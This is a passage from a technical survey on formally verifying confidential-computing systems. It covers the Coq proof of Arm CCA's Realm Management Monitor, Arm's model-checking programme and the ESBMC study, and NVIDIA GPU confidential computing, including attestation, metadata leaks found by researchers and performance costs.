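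### Proving code that runs on many cores

Li and colleagues built a framework called VIA to carry out the proof in Coq, a proof assistant that checks every step of a human-written argument. The proof connects the code to a readable specification through 43 abstraction layers, with a refinement proof at each step. One layer covers the locks, three cover the EL3 monitor and 39 cover the RMM. The hardware model at the bottom and an idealised machine at the top bring the total to 45.

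Komodo avoided concurrency by confining its monitor and enclaves to one core. That would not work for a cloud server, where many cores need to call the RMM at once. The RMM gives every page its own lock, and it locks a Realm's four-level page table (T0 to T3) level by level. To change an entry in T3, a core locks T0, reads T1's location from it, locks T1, and only then releases T0. It repeats this down to T3. This technique, called hand-over-hand locking, lets a second core start at the top while the first is still working further down.

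The whole walk takes 12 steps. Two cores doing it together could in principle interleave their steps in 24!/(12!·12!) = 2,704,156 ways, although the locks rule out many of these, and real servers have far more than two cores. Li and colleagues avoid going through the cases by asking which steps can change places without changing the outcome:

- If another core does something just after this core acquires a lock, it could equally have done it just before. The other core's action can therefore move to before the acquisition.
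- If another core does something just before this core releases a lock, it could equally have done it just after, so its action can move to after the release.

Applying these rules to the first part of the walk moves every action by other cores to one side. This leaves an uninterrupted block, "walk to T1", which the next layer treats as a single step. The block can then change places with later actions by other cores, because they cannot alter T1 while this core holds its lock. By the same argument, the walk to T2 becomes one step, and so on down the table. This part of the proof took nine layers. At the end, each page-table operation behaves as if it happened instantly, which makes it easy to prove that no physical page ever fills two entries.

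#### When the processor reorders memory accesses

This reasoning assumes that all cores see memory accesses in the order the program makes them. Arm's rules are looser and allow other cores to see a core's second write before its first unless the programmer inserts a barrier instruction. This was one of the obstacles that kept Komodo on one core. Most RMM code is safe because it accesses shared data only while holding the appropriate lock, but a few places go without a lock for speed or to avoid deadlock.

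The verification exposed a bug in one of these places. Each Realm has a list of its virtual processors and a counter for them. To remove a virtual processor, the RMM clears its slot in the list and then lowers the counter. To destroy a whole Realm, the RMM first checks that the counter is zero. If one virtual processor is left and the hardware makes the lowered counter visible before the cleared slot, another core can read zero and release the list's memory for reuse while the slot still holds an entry. The prototype lacked the barrier that would prevent this.

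Li and colleagues proved most of the code on a simple model that keeps memory accesses in order, because proving every line directly against Arm's memory rules would have been too much work. They then proved that the code meets six conditions under which Arm's real ordering rules allow no additional behaviour. One condition is that the list of virtual processors must be empty whenever the RMM finds the counter at zero. Another is that the firmware must erase the processor's cached address translations whenever it removes a page from a page table.

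#### Secrets in leftover registers

The RMM mixes C and assembly, and functions in each language call functions in the other. Assembly code names the processor registers it uses, while C leaves that choice to the compiler. This difference can hide a leak. In one example from the paper, an assembly routine sets register x5 to zero and calls a C function. The compiled C function stores a secret in x5, then calls a second assembly routine that writes x5 to memory. A verifier that ignores what C does to registers will incorrectly report that the program wrote a zero.

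VIA relies on Arm's published calling convention, under which one register holds the result after a C function returns and a dozen others keep their old values. VIA marks the rest as unknown. Assembly code may overwrite an unknown register but must not depend on its value, and no register may be unknown when control passes to untrusted software.

The prototype broke this last rule because neither the RMM nor the EL3 monitor cleared the leftover registers before returning to the hypervisor. The RMM saves and restores Realms' registers, so the leftover registers could contain a Realm's data.

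### Comparing the real system with an ideal one

Whether the specification keeps Realms private matters more to a customer than whether the RMM matches it. Komodo used noninterference to define this kind of protection, but Li and colleagues could not use it for CCA. Noninterference would forbid the hypervisor from affecting a Realm's private memory, and CCA deliberately lets the hypervisor take pages back without the Realm's permission. They adopted weaker definitions instead. Confidentiality means that only the Realm can observe changes to its private data. Integrity means that the Realm never observes a change it did not make. An access may fail, but if it succeeds it must return what the Realm last stored.

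To prove these properties, they defined an imaginary machine that is secure by construction. In it, each Realm has its own physically separate memory, and each of its virtual processors has its own registers. The hypervisor and the RMM cannot access either. In the real system, the Realms, the hypervisor and the RMM share the same physical memory and registers, and only the page tables, the granule protection table and the firmware keep them apart.

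The proof then runs the two machines side by side. Write s for a state of the real system, t for a state of the ideal one, and R(s, t) for the claim that they correspond. The main obligation is:

if R(s, t) and s → s′, then there is a t′ such that t → t′ and R(s′, t′)

Every Realm access must also return the same data in the real and ideal systems. If this holds for every step by a Realm, the hypervisor or the RMM, induction again extends it to whole runs. The hypervisor would then be unable to read or alter a Realm's data in the real system, because it cannot do so in the ideal one.

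Suppose a Realm stores the number 7 at address A, which the RMM has mapped to physical page P. In the real system P now holds 7, and in the ideal one the Realm's separate memory holds 7 at A. The hypervisor then takes P back, and the RMM unmaps A and fills P with zeros. The two systems now hold different values, but R only requires a match for addresses that the Realm's page table still maps. The Realm's next attempt to read A fails, so it never reads the zero.

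Finally, the proof must rule out two Realms, or two addresses in one Realm, sharing a page. It does this by showing that each data page belongs to exactly one pair of Realm and address. Trying to prove security exposed a bug here too, after matching the code to the specification had already caught several others. The prototype let the hypervisor create two data pages, P and Q, for the same address A. The hypervisor could then have the RMM unmap P and map Q in its place, so the Realm would read whatever was in Q instead of the 7 it had stored at A, which violates integrity.

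#### What the 200 lines leave out

Realms have to communicate, so the ideal machine includes six declassification rules. Two concern memory, allowing a Realm's initial contents to come from outside and letting a Realm use shared memory beyond its protected address range. The other four cover registers that become visible when a Realm stops running or makes a call. For example, a call to the hypervisor exposes seven general-purpose registers that carry its arguments.

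The Coq development has 20,600 lines. Li and colleagues emphasise that a reader needs to trust only the specification of the ideal machine, about 200 lines, because the proof connects everything else to it. A person can review that in an afternoon, which is a real advance in readability. But those lines cover only the security specification, and the 1,400-line hardware model must also match Arm's processors for the theorem to apply to them. The proof reasons about C source code, so a compiler bug could still break the firmware.

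The proof also does not cover boot. Its induction assumes that the real and ideal machines correspond when the system starts, but the team did not verify the assembly code that sets up this state, about 100 lines in the RMM and 500 in the EL3 monitor. They also did not verify the cryptographic library that the RMM uses for remote attestation. The theorem therefore covers the isolation of a running Realm, but the evidence a customer sees about that Realm comes partly from unverified code.

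The threat model excludes side channels and availability, as is usual for TEEs. It also excludes faults that software deliberately induces in the hardware, and all attacks that need physical access, such as replaying old memory contents or probing the memory bus.

Columbia Engineering's *New computing architecture protects sensitive private data* quotes the team as saying it proved "that the firmware is correct and secure". That is a fair description of the prototype, given the exclusions above. Li and colleagues reasonably called theirs the first such proof for a confidential computing architecture. They pointed out that SEV-SNP and TDX at the time depended on complex firmware and microcode with no proof.

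#### The cost in speed

No CCA processor existed to measure in 2022. The team ran the full software on Arm's emulator to show that it worked, then estimated its speed on an older development board. The board could not enforce the boundary between worlds, but the modified firmware did nearly all the work it would do on a CCA processor. Calling the hypervisor from a VM and returning took 1,865 nanoseconds with CCA, compared with 362 without it. With CCA, the call has to pass through the RMM and the EL3 monitor in both directions, and each saves and restores registers.

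Ordinary programs make such calls less often, so the slowdown is smaller. Memcached, a data cache that handles a lot of network traffic, left the VM about a million times in a nine-second run. At 1.5 extra microseconds each, that adds 1.5 seconds of work, or 0.75 seconds for each of the VM's two processors, a slowdown of about 8%. Most of the seven benchmarks lost less performance than that, but the worst, the MongoDB database, lost 18%. Li and colleagues expected real hardware to do better on programs like these because it would deliver interrupts directly to a Realm.

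### Arm's own programme: a theorem about the specification, a search through the code

The specification and code of Arm's product kept changing, and a 20,600-line proof is awkward to update each time. *A Verification Methodology for the Arm® Confidential Computing Architecture* (Fox, Stockwell and colleagues, 2023) describes a second verification programme that ran alongside development and that Arm's product teams adopted. It combines theorem proving, model checking and tests designed to expose concurrency bugs. By then, four of the paper's seven authors worked at Amazon Web Services, whose Nitro Isolation Engine later shipped with its own proof.

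The programme starts from the specification of the RMM's commands. For each command, Arm lists the conditions under which it must fail, what must be true after it succeeds, and which parts of the system's state it may change. For the command that hands over a page, with the page at address a, one failure condition and the main success conditions amount to:

state(a) ≠ UNDELEGATED ⟹ result = input error

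success ⟹ state(a) = DELEGATED and world(a) = Realm

Arm's engineers first check that the specification itself makes sense. *Verification of the Realm Management Monitor ABI* (Vafeiadi Bila, 2024) explains how they translate it by hand into HOL4, another proof assistant. The translation often exposes ambiguous wording. The engineers also write an executable version of each command and prove that it meets the specification's conditions. They can then run a Realm from creation to destruction inside HOL4. This check is useful because a specification with contradictory conditions could rule out bad outcomes only because it rules out all behaviour.

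The main theorem is an invariant, a statement that stays true whatever commands the hypervisor issues. It covers the consistency of Realms, their virtual processors and their page tables. It requires that each page of a Realm's private data appear only once in the Realm's protected addresses and be reachable only by its owner. The hypervisor's trick of preparing two data pages for one address aims to create the same kind of confusion between pages and addresses, so an invariant like this is worth having before anyone writes code. It falls short of the Columbia theorem because it concerns ownership in the specification and doesn't cover what the C code does or what the compiler leaves in a register.

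For the code, Arm uses CBMC, a bounded model checker for C. An automatically generated test program puts the RMM into an arbitrary state with arbitrary arguments, runs one command, and checks that the result satisfies the specification. As in Serval, a solver then looks for any starting state and arguments that make a check fail. The method has several limits:

- CBMC unrolls each loop a fixed number of times. A failure that needs more rounds stays invisible unless the tool also proves that no further rounds can occur.
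- The test program runs a single command by itself, so it does not explore what happens when two cores run commands together. The reordering bug in the list of virtual processors would not show up.
- The check cannot catch a mistake that the specification permits, which is why the HOL4 work is needed.

Tools can use only part of the specification. According to slides by Arm (2024), the conditions for commands are mostly formal, while written rules, diagrams and tables describe other behaviour, such as interrupts, exceptions, and measurement and attestation. Tests generated from the formal part don't cover this other behaviour, which has to be checked by other methods.

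CBMC found real violations, and Arm's engineers confirmed and fixed several. When a check fails, CBMC also produces a concrete sequence of states leading to the failure, which is easier for a firmware developer to act on than a stuck proof. The RMM changes often, so Arm's choice of a weaker method that engineers can rerun looks sensible, as long as nobody describes the result as a proof of the whole firmware.

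### The ESBMC study and its 23 violations

A model checker is a complicated program with its own assumptions. Wu, Xiong and colleagues (*Verifying components of Arm® Confidential Computing Architecture with ESBMC*, 2024) tested how much this matters by running a second tool, ESBMC, on Arm's generated test programs. The team included two Arm employees.

On eight RMM commands, CBMC reported 45 failed checks and ESBMC at least 68. The difference is the 23 "new violations" in the paper. They came from three commands:

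| Command | Failed checks, CBMC | Failed checks, ESBMC |
|---|---|---|
| Activate a Realm | 0 | 3 |
| Destroy a Realm | 1 | 17 |
| Remove a data page | 22 | At least 26 |

The last figure is a minimum because ESBMC timed out after 5,000 seconds. For activation, the failures concern the command's result and the state of the Realm afterwards. For destruction, they also include impossible counts of references to a page, locks that should be held but are not, and an error code outside the permitted range. One of the destruction entries means only that ESBMC had not unrolled a loop far enough. For removing a data page, the failures include page numbers and addresses beyond their limits.

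A failed check is far from proof of a security hole, and Wu and colleagues had confirmed only one of these 23 cases when they wrote, because ESBMC's explanations run to hundreds or thousands of states and are hard to read. The confirmed case, in the command that destroys a Realm, was caused by the conversion of a pointer to an integer. The code treats a pointer as an error code if its value falls in the last 4,095 addresses of the address range. ESBMC accounted for the possibility that real data might be stored there, but CBMC did not, and a CBMC developer confirmed that its memory model had a bug. Wu and colleagues note that this conversion can affect the other checks in the same test, so many of the 16 extra failures there may share one cause. Arm had already written a fix, which was awaiting review.

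The episode casts more doubt on CBMC's clean results than on the RMM. CBMC had reported no failures for the activation command, but its model of memory was wrong. Running two independent tools on the same tests is an easy way to catch such errors, at least for commands where both finish. Neither tool dealt with concurrency here, and ESBMC's developers list data races in multi-threaded programs as future work.

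### From the verified prototype to today's firmware

Li and colleagues verified an early prototype of the firmware. A later article by Li, Li and colleagues, *Enabling Realms with the Arm Confidential Compute Architecture*, reports that Arm confirmed the bugs they had found, used the results to improve the firmware, and then released it as open source, where it "continues to evolve". The Trusted Firmware project maintains the open-source version, TF-RMM, with five maintainers from Arm and one from NVIDIA.

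The interface has changed since the proof. The verified prototype offered the hypervisor 19 commands, including separate ones to map and unmap a protected data page. Version 1.0 of the specification drops these two and adds others, such as commands to merge page tables and to control whether an address counts as private memory. Version 1.1 adds far more commands than 1.0 did, and more than the prototype had in total. Vafeiadi Bila counts 19 new commands for attaching devices to a Realm and nine for Planes, which divide a Realm into mutually isolated parts.

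Trusted Firmware's *Realm Management Monitor* (2026), the project's April 2026 documentation, records partial CBMC support in version 0.4.0 and its extension to six more commands in version 0.5.0. Version 0.5.0 also added a script that compares each CBMC run with a stored baseline and flags additional failures. This catches new bugs but is weaker than requiring every check to pass. Version 0.8.0 implements Planes and device assignment, and its list of upcoming work still includes wider CBMC coverage. The Coq proof does not appear among the project's regular checks.

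Version 0.4.0 fixed a problem with erasing cached address translations when the RMM destroys a page table. Li and colleagues had proved for the prototype that the firmware erases these translations whenever it removes a mapping. The same version fixed a path on which the RMM could return without releasing a lock, and version 0.6.0 fixed a deadlock in the command that creates a virtual processor. These fixes don't contradict the 2022 theorem, which concerns different code, but a proof would have to rule out bugs like these again each time the code changes.

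Some later changes reduce the damage that an unproved part could do. In version 0.7.0, Trusted Firmware moved attestation and random-number generation out of the RMM's privileged core into separate programs with fewer rights, so a mistake in the cryptographic code should be less likely to affect Realm memory. Device assignment, however, extends the trusted computing base well beyond the memory isolation that Li and colleagues verified. The RMM now includes code to authenticate devices, exchange keys with them and manage their access to Realms.

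Processors with CCA have now shipped, but not every new Arm chip has it because the hardware extension behind Realms is optional. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that its Cobalt 200 server processor implements CCA and can isolate a VM's memory from the hypervisor. VMs on the processor became generally available at Microsoft's Ignite conference in November 2026, according to Spcnet.it's *Azure Cobalt 200* (2026). Customers may still be unable to rent a Realm. Microsoft's *New Azure Cobalt 200 VMs deliver 50 performance improvement*, which announced the preview earlier in 2026, listed default memory encryption as the security feature and did not mention CCA or a confidential VM type.

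## 2022 to 2026: NVIDIA GPUs join the protected boundary

A confidential VM protects a customer's code and data only while they stay inside the processor and the VM's private memory. Large AI models run mostly on GPUs, which have their own memory and connect to the processor over PCIe, the standard link between a processor and its devices. A customer who attached an ordinary GPU to a confidential VM would have to send prompts and model weights out of the protected area, where whoever controls the host could read them.

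Network cards and disks don't raise this problem because they only carry or store data, so the VM can encrypt it first. A GPU has to compute on the data it receives, so it needs the plaintext. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues) cites earlier attacks that reconstructed neural networks by observing traffic on the memory and PCIe buses.

NVIDIA introduced GPU confidential computing (GPU-CC), which extends a confidential VM's protection to a GPU, with the Hopper generation it announced in 2022. NVIDIA opened the feature to early users of its H100 GPU in July 2023 and made it generally available with version 12.4 of CUDA, its platform for running programs on GPUs. GPU-CC needs a confidential VM on an AMD or Intel processor, because that VM runs the GPU's driver and holds the data before and after the GPU processes it. Most applications run unchanged, although NVIDIA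 (2025) lists dozens of CUDA functions that do not work in this mode.

NVIDIA keeps much of the design secret. It has published the source code for its kernel drivers and attestation tools, but not for the GPU's firmware or the CUDA driver that applications use. Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, pieced together the rest from the open code, NVIDIA's patents and their own experiments, and presented their findings at the MLSys conference in 2026.

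### Startup, step by step

On an H100, the Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first and checks firmware. The GPU System Processor (GSP) manages the GPU. The Secure Processor (SEC2) verifies and decrypts what the VM sends, but it cannot encrypt. The copy engines move data in both directions and can encrypt and decrypt it.

Gu and colleagues reconstruct the startup roughly like this:

1. An administrator switches the GPU into confidential mode. A memory chip on the card stores the setting, which takes effect at the next reset.
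2. The FSP starts from code in permanent memory, which checks the signature on the FSP's firmware. Some boards carry a separate security chip that checks this firmware too.
3. The driver in the confidential VM places two more firmware images in unprotected memory and tells the FSP where to find the first. The FSP copies the first image, checks NVIDIA's signature on it and lets it run. That image then copies and checks the second, which manages the GPU from then on. If the host alters either image, the check fails.
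4. The driver and the GSP open a session using SPDM, the standard protocol by which a host authenticates a device and sets up keys with it. Each side sends the other a public value and combines the value it receives with a secret of its own. Both arrive at the same master secret, but a host that records the messages cannot compute it.
5. The driver and the GPU derive 44 keys from the master secret.
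6. Software in the VM requests the GPU's attestation report and checks it. If the report passes, the software or the user sets a "ready" bit, and the driver starts accepting work.

The user can also set the ready bit by hand without checking anything. The last step therefore protects a customer only if the VM's own software enforces it.

The GSP uses six of the 44 keys: two for commands and replies, two for memory transfers and two for reports of memory faults. SEC2 also uses six: one data key and one signing key for each of applications, the kernel driver and memory erasure. The other 32 belong to the eight logical copy engines. Each engine has four keys, one per direction of transfer for applications and one per direction for the kernel driver.

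### Plaintext behind a firewall

The host can normally read and write a GPU's control registers and memory through PCIe address windows. In confidential mode, the GPU hides most of the registers and blocks access to the compute protected region. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that this region can take up about 90% of the GPU's memory.

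Gu and colleagues tested the block on registers by reading the H100's whole 16 MB register window four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned a non-zero value and 80.25% returned an error. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 locations still returned non-zero values. No public documentation explains what all of these locations do, and the team asked NVIDIA to publish their purpose.

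Data inside the H100's protected region is in plaintext. AMD and Intel processors encrypt a confidential VM's memory because the memory modules are separate parts that someone could tap or remove. The H100's memory is in the same package as the GPU, and NVIDIA relies on blocking access to it. An attacker would have to open the package and probe the connections inside, which NVIDIA's threat model excludes. NVIDIA notes that the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, which has external memory chips, does encrypt the traffic to them.

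Once a compute engine has accessed the protected region, the GPU also stops that engine from accessing memory outside the region, so a GPU program cannot simply copy secrets to memory the host can read. Before the host can give the GPU to another customer, SEC2 deletes the session keys and wipes the memory.

### Crossing PCIe

The processor blocks the GPU from reading a confidential VM's private memory. Data therefore passes through a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that the VM, the GPU and the host can all access. To send model weights, software in the VM encrypts them in private memory and copies the encrypted weights into the buffer. The GPU fetches them, checks them and decrypts them inside the protected region. The GPU sends results back the same way.

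Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe how this encryption, AES-GCM with 256-bit keys, also detects tampering. For a key K, a message number n and a plaintext P, the sender computes a ciphertext C and a tag T:

(C, T) = Encrypt(K, n, P)

The receiver uses its own count for n and ignores any number that arrives with the message. If the host records message 7 and resends it in place of message 8, the GPU checks it with n = 8, the tag does not match, and the transfer fails. The transfer also fails if the host changes a byte of the ciphertext.

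The sender must never use the same key and number for two different messages, because this would weaken the encryption. Software therefore has to replace keys from time to time. In August 2025, NVIDIA did not yet support key replacement on Blackwell GPUs or in its mode for several Hopper GPUs. Users of the Hopper mode had to shut down and relaunch the VM to get new keys.

### What the attestation report contains

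The GPU's attestation report holds 64 measurement records. Each record gives the type of measurement, its size and a hash of a component, such as firmware or configuration. A separate block identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the startup firmware stored on the card. The report also includes the verifier's nonce and the GPU's signature.

Each GPU has a device identity key that NVIDIA fuses into the chip. The GPU combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive an attestation key, which signs the report. The identity key certifies the attestation key, and a certificate chain links the identity key to NVIDIA's root through two intermediate levels. NVIDIA's descriptions differ on whether the FSP or SEC2 produces the report, but this matters little to customers, who have to trust both.

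The verifier then downloads two manifests of reference values from NVIDIA, one for the driver version and one for the VBIOS, and compares them with the measurements. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists 31 detailed claims that a verifier can return in version 3.0 of the format. They fall into these groups:

| Subject | What the verifier returns | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Hardware model, architecture check, unique identifier, firmware manufacturer | The GPU |
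| Freshness | The nonce, and whether the report contains it | The verifier's request and the GPU |
| Signature | Whether the report is readable and correctly signed, whether its certificate matches the firmware, the certificates' expiry and revocation status, and any warning | The GPU and NVIDIA's certificate services |
| Versions | Driver version and VBIOS version | The GPU |
| Manifests | For each manifest, whether the verifier could fetch and read it, and whether its format, certificates, signature and version are right | NVIDIA |
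| Measurements | Whether the measurements match the manifests, and whether the manifests conflict | The GPU and NVIDIA |
| Settings | Whether secure boot is on, and whether debugging is on | The GPU |
| Links | Identifiers of the connections to switches between GPUs (optional) | The GPU |
| Issuer | Which service issued the result | The verifier |

The claims do not cover GPU kernels (the programs that run on the GPU), model weights or outputs, and they do not identify the confidential VM that is using the GPU. Attestation normally happens once at startup, before the customer's model reaches the GPU, so the measurements are the same whether the GPU goes on to run an approved medical model or something else. Only measured code in the VM can link the evidence to particular weights, and some AI services have tried to arrange this.

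#### The driver that nobody measured

The word "driver" in these claims is misleading. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user reported that GPU attestation still passed after they loaded a modified version of NVIDIA's kernel driver. A reply explained that the GPU measures its VBIOS, its fuses and the firmware the driver loads onto it, but not the driver itself.

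The kernel driver negotiates the session keys, so a malicious driver could give them to the host. The customer has to verify the driver's integrity through the CPU's attestation report, either directly or through measured code that checks the driver as it loads.

The user also asked how to reproduce the "driver" measurements without querying a GPU, but the reply didn't give a method. The clinic in the earlier example could calculate its VM's reference value itself, but it has to accept NVIDIA's values for the GPU's firmware. NVIDIA also makes the chip, signs the firmware, certifies the keys and often runs the verification service.

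Reference values can also become out of date after a legitimate repair. Some Hopper GPUs with a faulty memory channel can keep working after a repair that programs fuses to disable the channel permanently. This changes the GPU's measurements, and NVIDIA warned that drivers older than version 550.127.05 did not recognise the new values, so attestation failed on working GPUs.

### Joining the CPU's evidence to the GPU's

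A relying party needs evidence about both the confidential VM and the GPU. Composite attestation covers both in one result. Intel's Trust Authority service, for example, checks the TDX evidence itself and forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service. NVIDIA's service returns a signed result, and Intel's service checks that result's certificate and includes the result in its own. If NVIDIA's service is unavailable, the customer gets no result for the CPU either.

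NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes an NVIDIA service that checks GPU and CPU evidence together. Once the check succeeds, the customer can release secrets such as a model's decryption key to the VM.

The driver connects the VM to the GPU by authenticating the GPU and agreeing on keys with it during the SPDM session. No other GPU can decrypt data encrypted with those keys. Valid CPU and GPU evidence in one bundle does not by itself show this connection, because the GPU's claims do not identify a VM and a shared nonce would show only that both pieces of evidence are recent. The relying party therefore has to infer the connection in two steps: the CPU's report shows that approved software is running in the VM, and approved software sends data only to a GPU that it has authenticated.

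The clinic's host could slip a modified driver into the VM. The driver would send patient scans to an ordinary GPU but forward the clinic's nonce to a genuine H100 in another machine. That H100 would sign a valid report, and every GPU claim would pass. Only CPU-side verification can detect this, through a changed launch measurement or a failed check when the VM loads the driver. An attacker who can forge the CPU's report can evade that verification too, and such forgery became a practical concern for GPU workloads in October 2025.

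### Six paths between the VM and the GPU

Encrypting the bounce buffer is not enough if other traffic reveals or controls what the GPU does. Gu and colleagues identified six paths between the VM and the GPU, several of them adapted from older software designed for a trusted host.

Their test server had two 84-core AMD EPYC processors with SEV-SNP and eight 80 GB H100 GPUs. GPU-CC on this machine did not support several GPUs in one VM, so the team gave the test VM a single GPU. They tried two VMs, one with NVIDIA driver version 550 and the other with version 570.

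The researchers modified the open-source drivers to log each transfer and the keys it used. For the closed CUDA driver, they replaced OpenSSL, the encryption library it calls, with their own version that recorded the calls. They also read the shared memory from the hypervisor, as an attacker would.

| Path | What it carries | What they found protected | What they found exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
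| Commands to the GSP | The driver's requests and the GPU's replies | Contents | Queue positions, sequence numbers and other headers |
| Transfers through the GSP | Data that the driver reads or writes in GPU memory | Contents | Some information about size, through timing |
| Memory faults | Details of invalid memory accesses | Contents | A pointer that changes with each new fault |
| Unified virtual memory | Operations that manage memory shared by the CPU and GPU | Most commands and queues | SEC2's queue pointers and completion signals |
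| Memory erasure | Commands to wipe freed memory | Commands, against alteration only | The commands themselves and their completion signals |
| CUDA | User data, GPU kernels, their arguments and launch settings | Unknown | Unknown |

The clearest leak is in the queue that carries commands to the GSP. The driver encrypts each command but leaves the surrounding queue in plaintext. An attacker first has to find the queue in the VM's memory, which is easy because a table lists the addresses of all the queue's pages, starting with the table's own address. The hypervisor can check the start of each 4 KB page until it finds a page that begins with that page's own address. A VM with 64 GB of memory has about 16.8 million pages, few enough for a program to search.

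The attacker can use the table to follow the read and write positions and see when the driver issues commands. A header field that counts the parts of a long command can also reveal the command's type. Changing the positions could make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands, although the attacker cannot alter their encrypted contents undetected. Gu and colleagues say this may partly undermine the integrity of execution, but they do not report using it to change a model's output or recover user data.

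The team timed 4,394 transfer operations through the GSP over the life of a VM, 453 reads and 3,941 writes. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about equally long because command overhead accounted for most of the time. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. An observer could therefore tell large transfers from small ones, which reveals far less than reading their contents would.

The remaining gaps exist mostly because SEC2 cannot encrypt. It checks signatures on the commands it receives, so a host should gain nothing by redirecting it to a false command. But SEC2 has no key for protecting its replies, and the host can alter the signal the driver uses to detect that an operation has finished. For memory erasure, the driver takes that signal to mean that freed memory no longer holds secrets.

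The team could not resolve the CUDA path, which carries the prompts, weights and GPU kernels that customers care about most. They saw the CUDA driver obtain keys for SEC2 and the copy engines and call encryption functions. This fits NVIDIA's description but doesn't show that every sensitive item is encrypted. In their conference slides, Gu and colleagues conclude that GPU-CC "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it". That seems fair for the paths they could inspect.

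Gu and colleagues disclosed their findings to NVIDIA's product security team and recommended encrypting the queue metadata and hiding the timing differences. In their paper, they do not report a response from NVIDIA or whether the company fixed anything. They note that newer drivers use separate keys for memory erasure, whereas an earlier design used the same signing key for erasure and other operations. One of the new keys is so far unused, and they speculate that NVIDIA may plan to encrypt the erasure commands with it.

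### Several GPUs, encrypted links and direct memory access

Large models often need more memory than one GPU has. NVIDIA connects the GPUs in a server through switches and NVLink, its high-speed link. On Hopper, encrypting this traffic would require passing it through the copy engines, which would slow some workloads. NVIDIA instead introduced Protected PCIe, a mode that changes the threat model to treat NVLink as trusted and leaves its traffic unencrypted.

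In this mode, one confidential VM receives all eight GPUs and four switches in a server, so no other customer shares the links. Attestation covers both the GPUs and the switches. A reply in the forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirms that a physical attack could expose the NVLink data, but suggests that equipment to decode it may be hard to obtain. That difficulty offers some practical protection, but a weaker guarantee than encryption.

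Blackwell, the next generation, has hardware that encrypts NVLink traffic at close to full speed, but software support came later. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described a mode with up to eight Blackwell GPUs in one VM, but according to NVIDIA's release notes from the same month, the software still supported only one GPU per VM. A user in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* later reported running systems of eight B200 GPUs with encrypted NVLink on driver version 590.

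Blackwell is also designed for trusted I/O, which would remove the bounce buffer. The TDISP protocol controls how a device joins a confidential VM, SPDM authenticates the device, and a PCIe feature called IDE encrypts the link. Trusted firmware on the CPU side checks the GPU's identity and measurements and passes the evidence to the VM, which decides whether to accept the device. If it does, the GPU can read and write the VM's private memory directly.

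Trusted I/O should give stronger evidence that a GPU belongs to a particular VM, because the processor would track the assignment. But it also increases the damage a GPU bug could do, since faulty GPU firmware could reach private data in the VM. When a bounce buffer is used instead, the processor confines the GPU to memory that the VM has explicitly shared.

Deployment had only begun by early 2026. Gu and colleagues report that with driver version 590, Hopper and Blackwell still supported only bounce buffers for encrypted transfers. Linux gained initial support for PCIe link encryption (IDE) and device authentication in version 6.19, released in February 2026. CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, warned that an attacker with physical or low-level access might make an IDE receiver accept stale or corrupted data. To fix this, manufacturers have to implement a correction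 to the standard.

NVIDIA's Rubin generation extends confidential computing from a server to a whole rack. VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72, announced at the CES trade show in 2026, encrypts every bus across 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the NVLink network between them. The verifier therefore has to check 108 processors as well as the switches, and confirm that they form one system. NVIDIA's talk at the CC Summit (2026) presented this as one of the new challenges for attestation.

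### What it costs in speed

GPU-CC slows AI work in two main ways. The CPU has to encrypt and authenticate each request to launch work on the GPU, which adds proportionally more time when the pieces of work are small. Encryption also limits how fast data can move between the CPU and GPU. Neither slowdown affects the GPU's own calculations on plaintext in its memory.

NVIDIA measured the effect of confidential mode on an HGX B300, a Blackwell Ultra system, with an Intel TDX processor. It ran Qwen3.5, a language model with 397 billion parameters, with the mode on and off at different numbers of simultaneous requests. Each request produced 1,024 tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

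| Simultaneous requests | Loss of throughput, 1,024-token input | Loss of throughput, 8,192-token input |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 16 | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

Throughput fell by an average of about 4.9% for the shorter inputs and 2.8% for the longer ones. Median time per output token rose by 0.9% to 8.1%. NVIDIA advertises "98% of performance", but only two of the 14 throughput results reached that level. Even so, a loss of a few percent is unlikely to be the main reason to leave the protection off.

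These are the manufacturer's own figures for one model, with software tuned to reduce the overhead. For example, the serving program copied finished tokens back to the CPU in the background so that the GPU did not have to wait. The baseline also ran in a virtual machine, so the figures exclude the overhead of virtualisation. NVIDIA also measured the time to the first token but left it out of its published table. For Rubin, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises "near-native performance" without giving measurements.

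### No named proof of the GPU

Nertney and Mandakolathur write that immutability and formal verification "provide the foundation" for a root of trust, but they do not name a theorem, tool or verified component that a customer could check. Gu and colleagues do not identify a formal proof of the GPU's firmware or hardware either. NVIDIA may have verified parts of the design internally, but nobody outside the company can judge what such a proof covers unless NVIDIA publishes the specification and assumptions.

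Researchers have formally analysed SPDM, but that work does not show that NVIDIA implemented the protocol correctly or that the GPU's firewall works. Li and colleagues could prove isolation for Arm's prototype because they had its source code and a model of the hardware. NVIDIA's equivalent firmware is closed source, and its signature shows who approved it but not whether it is correct. Anyone running a confidential AI workload on an NVIDIA GPU therefore has to trust NVIDIA for the GPU half of the isolation, even if the CPU half has been formally verified.

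## 2023 to 2026: proofs for AMD, Intel and RISC-V confidential virtual machines

Some proofs about AMD, Intel and RISC-V processors cover code that runs on the machine, while others cover a model that researchers built from a manufacturer's manual. Suppose that, according to the manual, the firmware refuses to assign a page that already has an owner. A researcher writes this check into a model and uses a solver to confirm that no page in the model ever gets two owners. This is useful because the manual's rules might have contradicted each other or left a gap. But if a programmer forgot the check when writing the firmware, the machine is insecure even though the result about the model is true.

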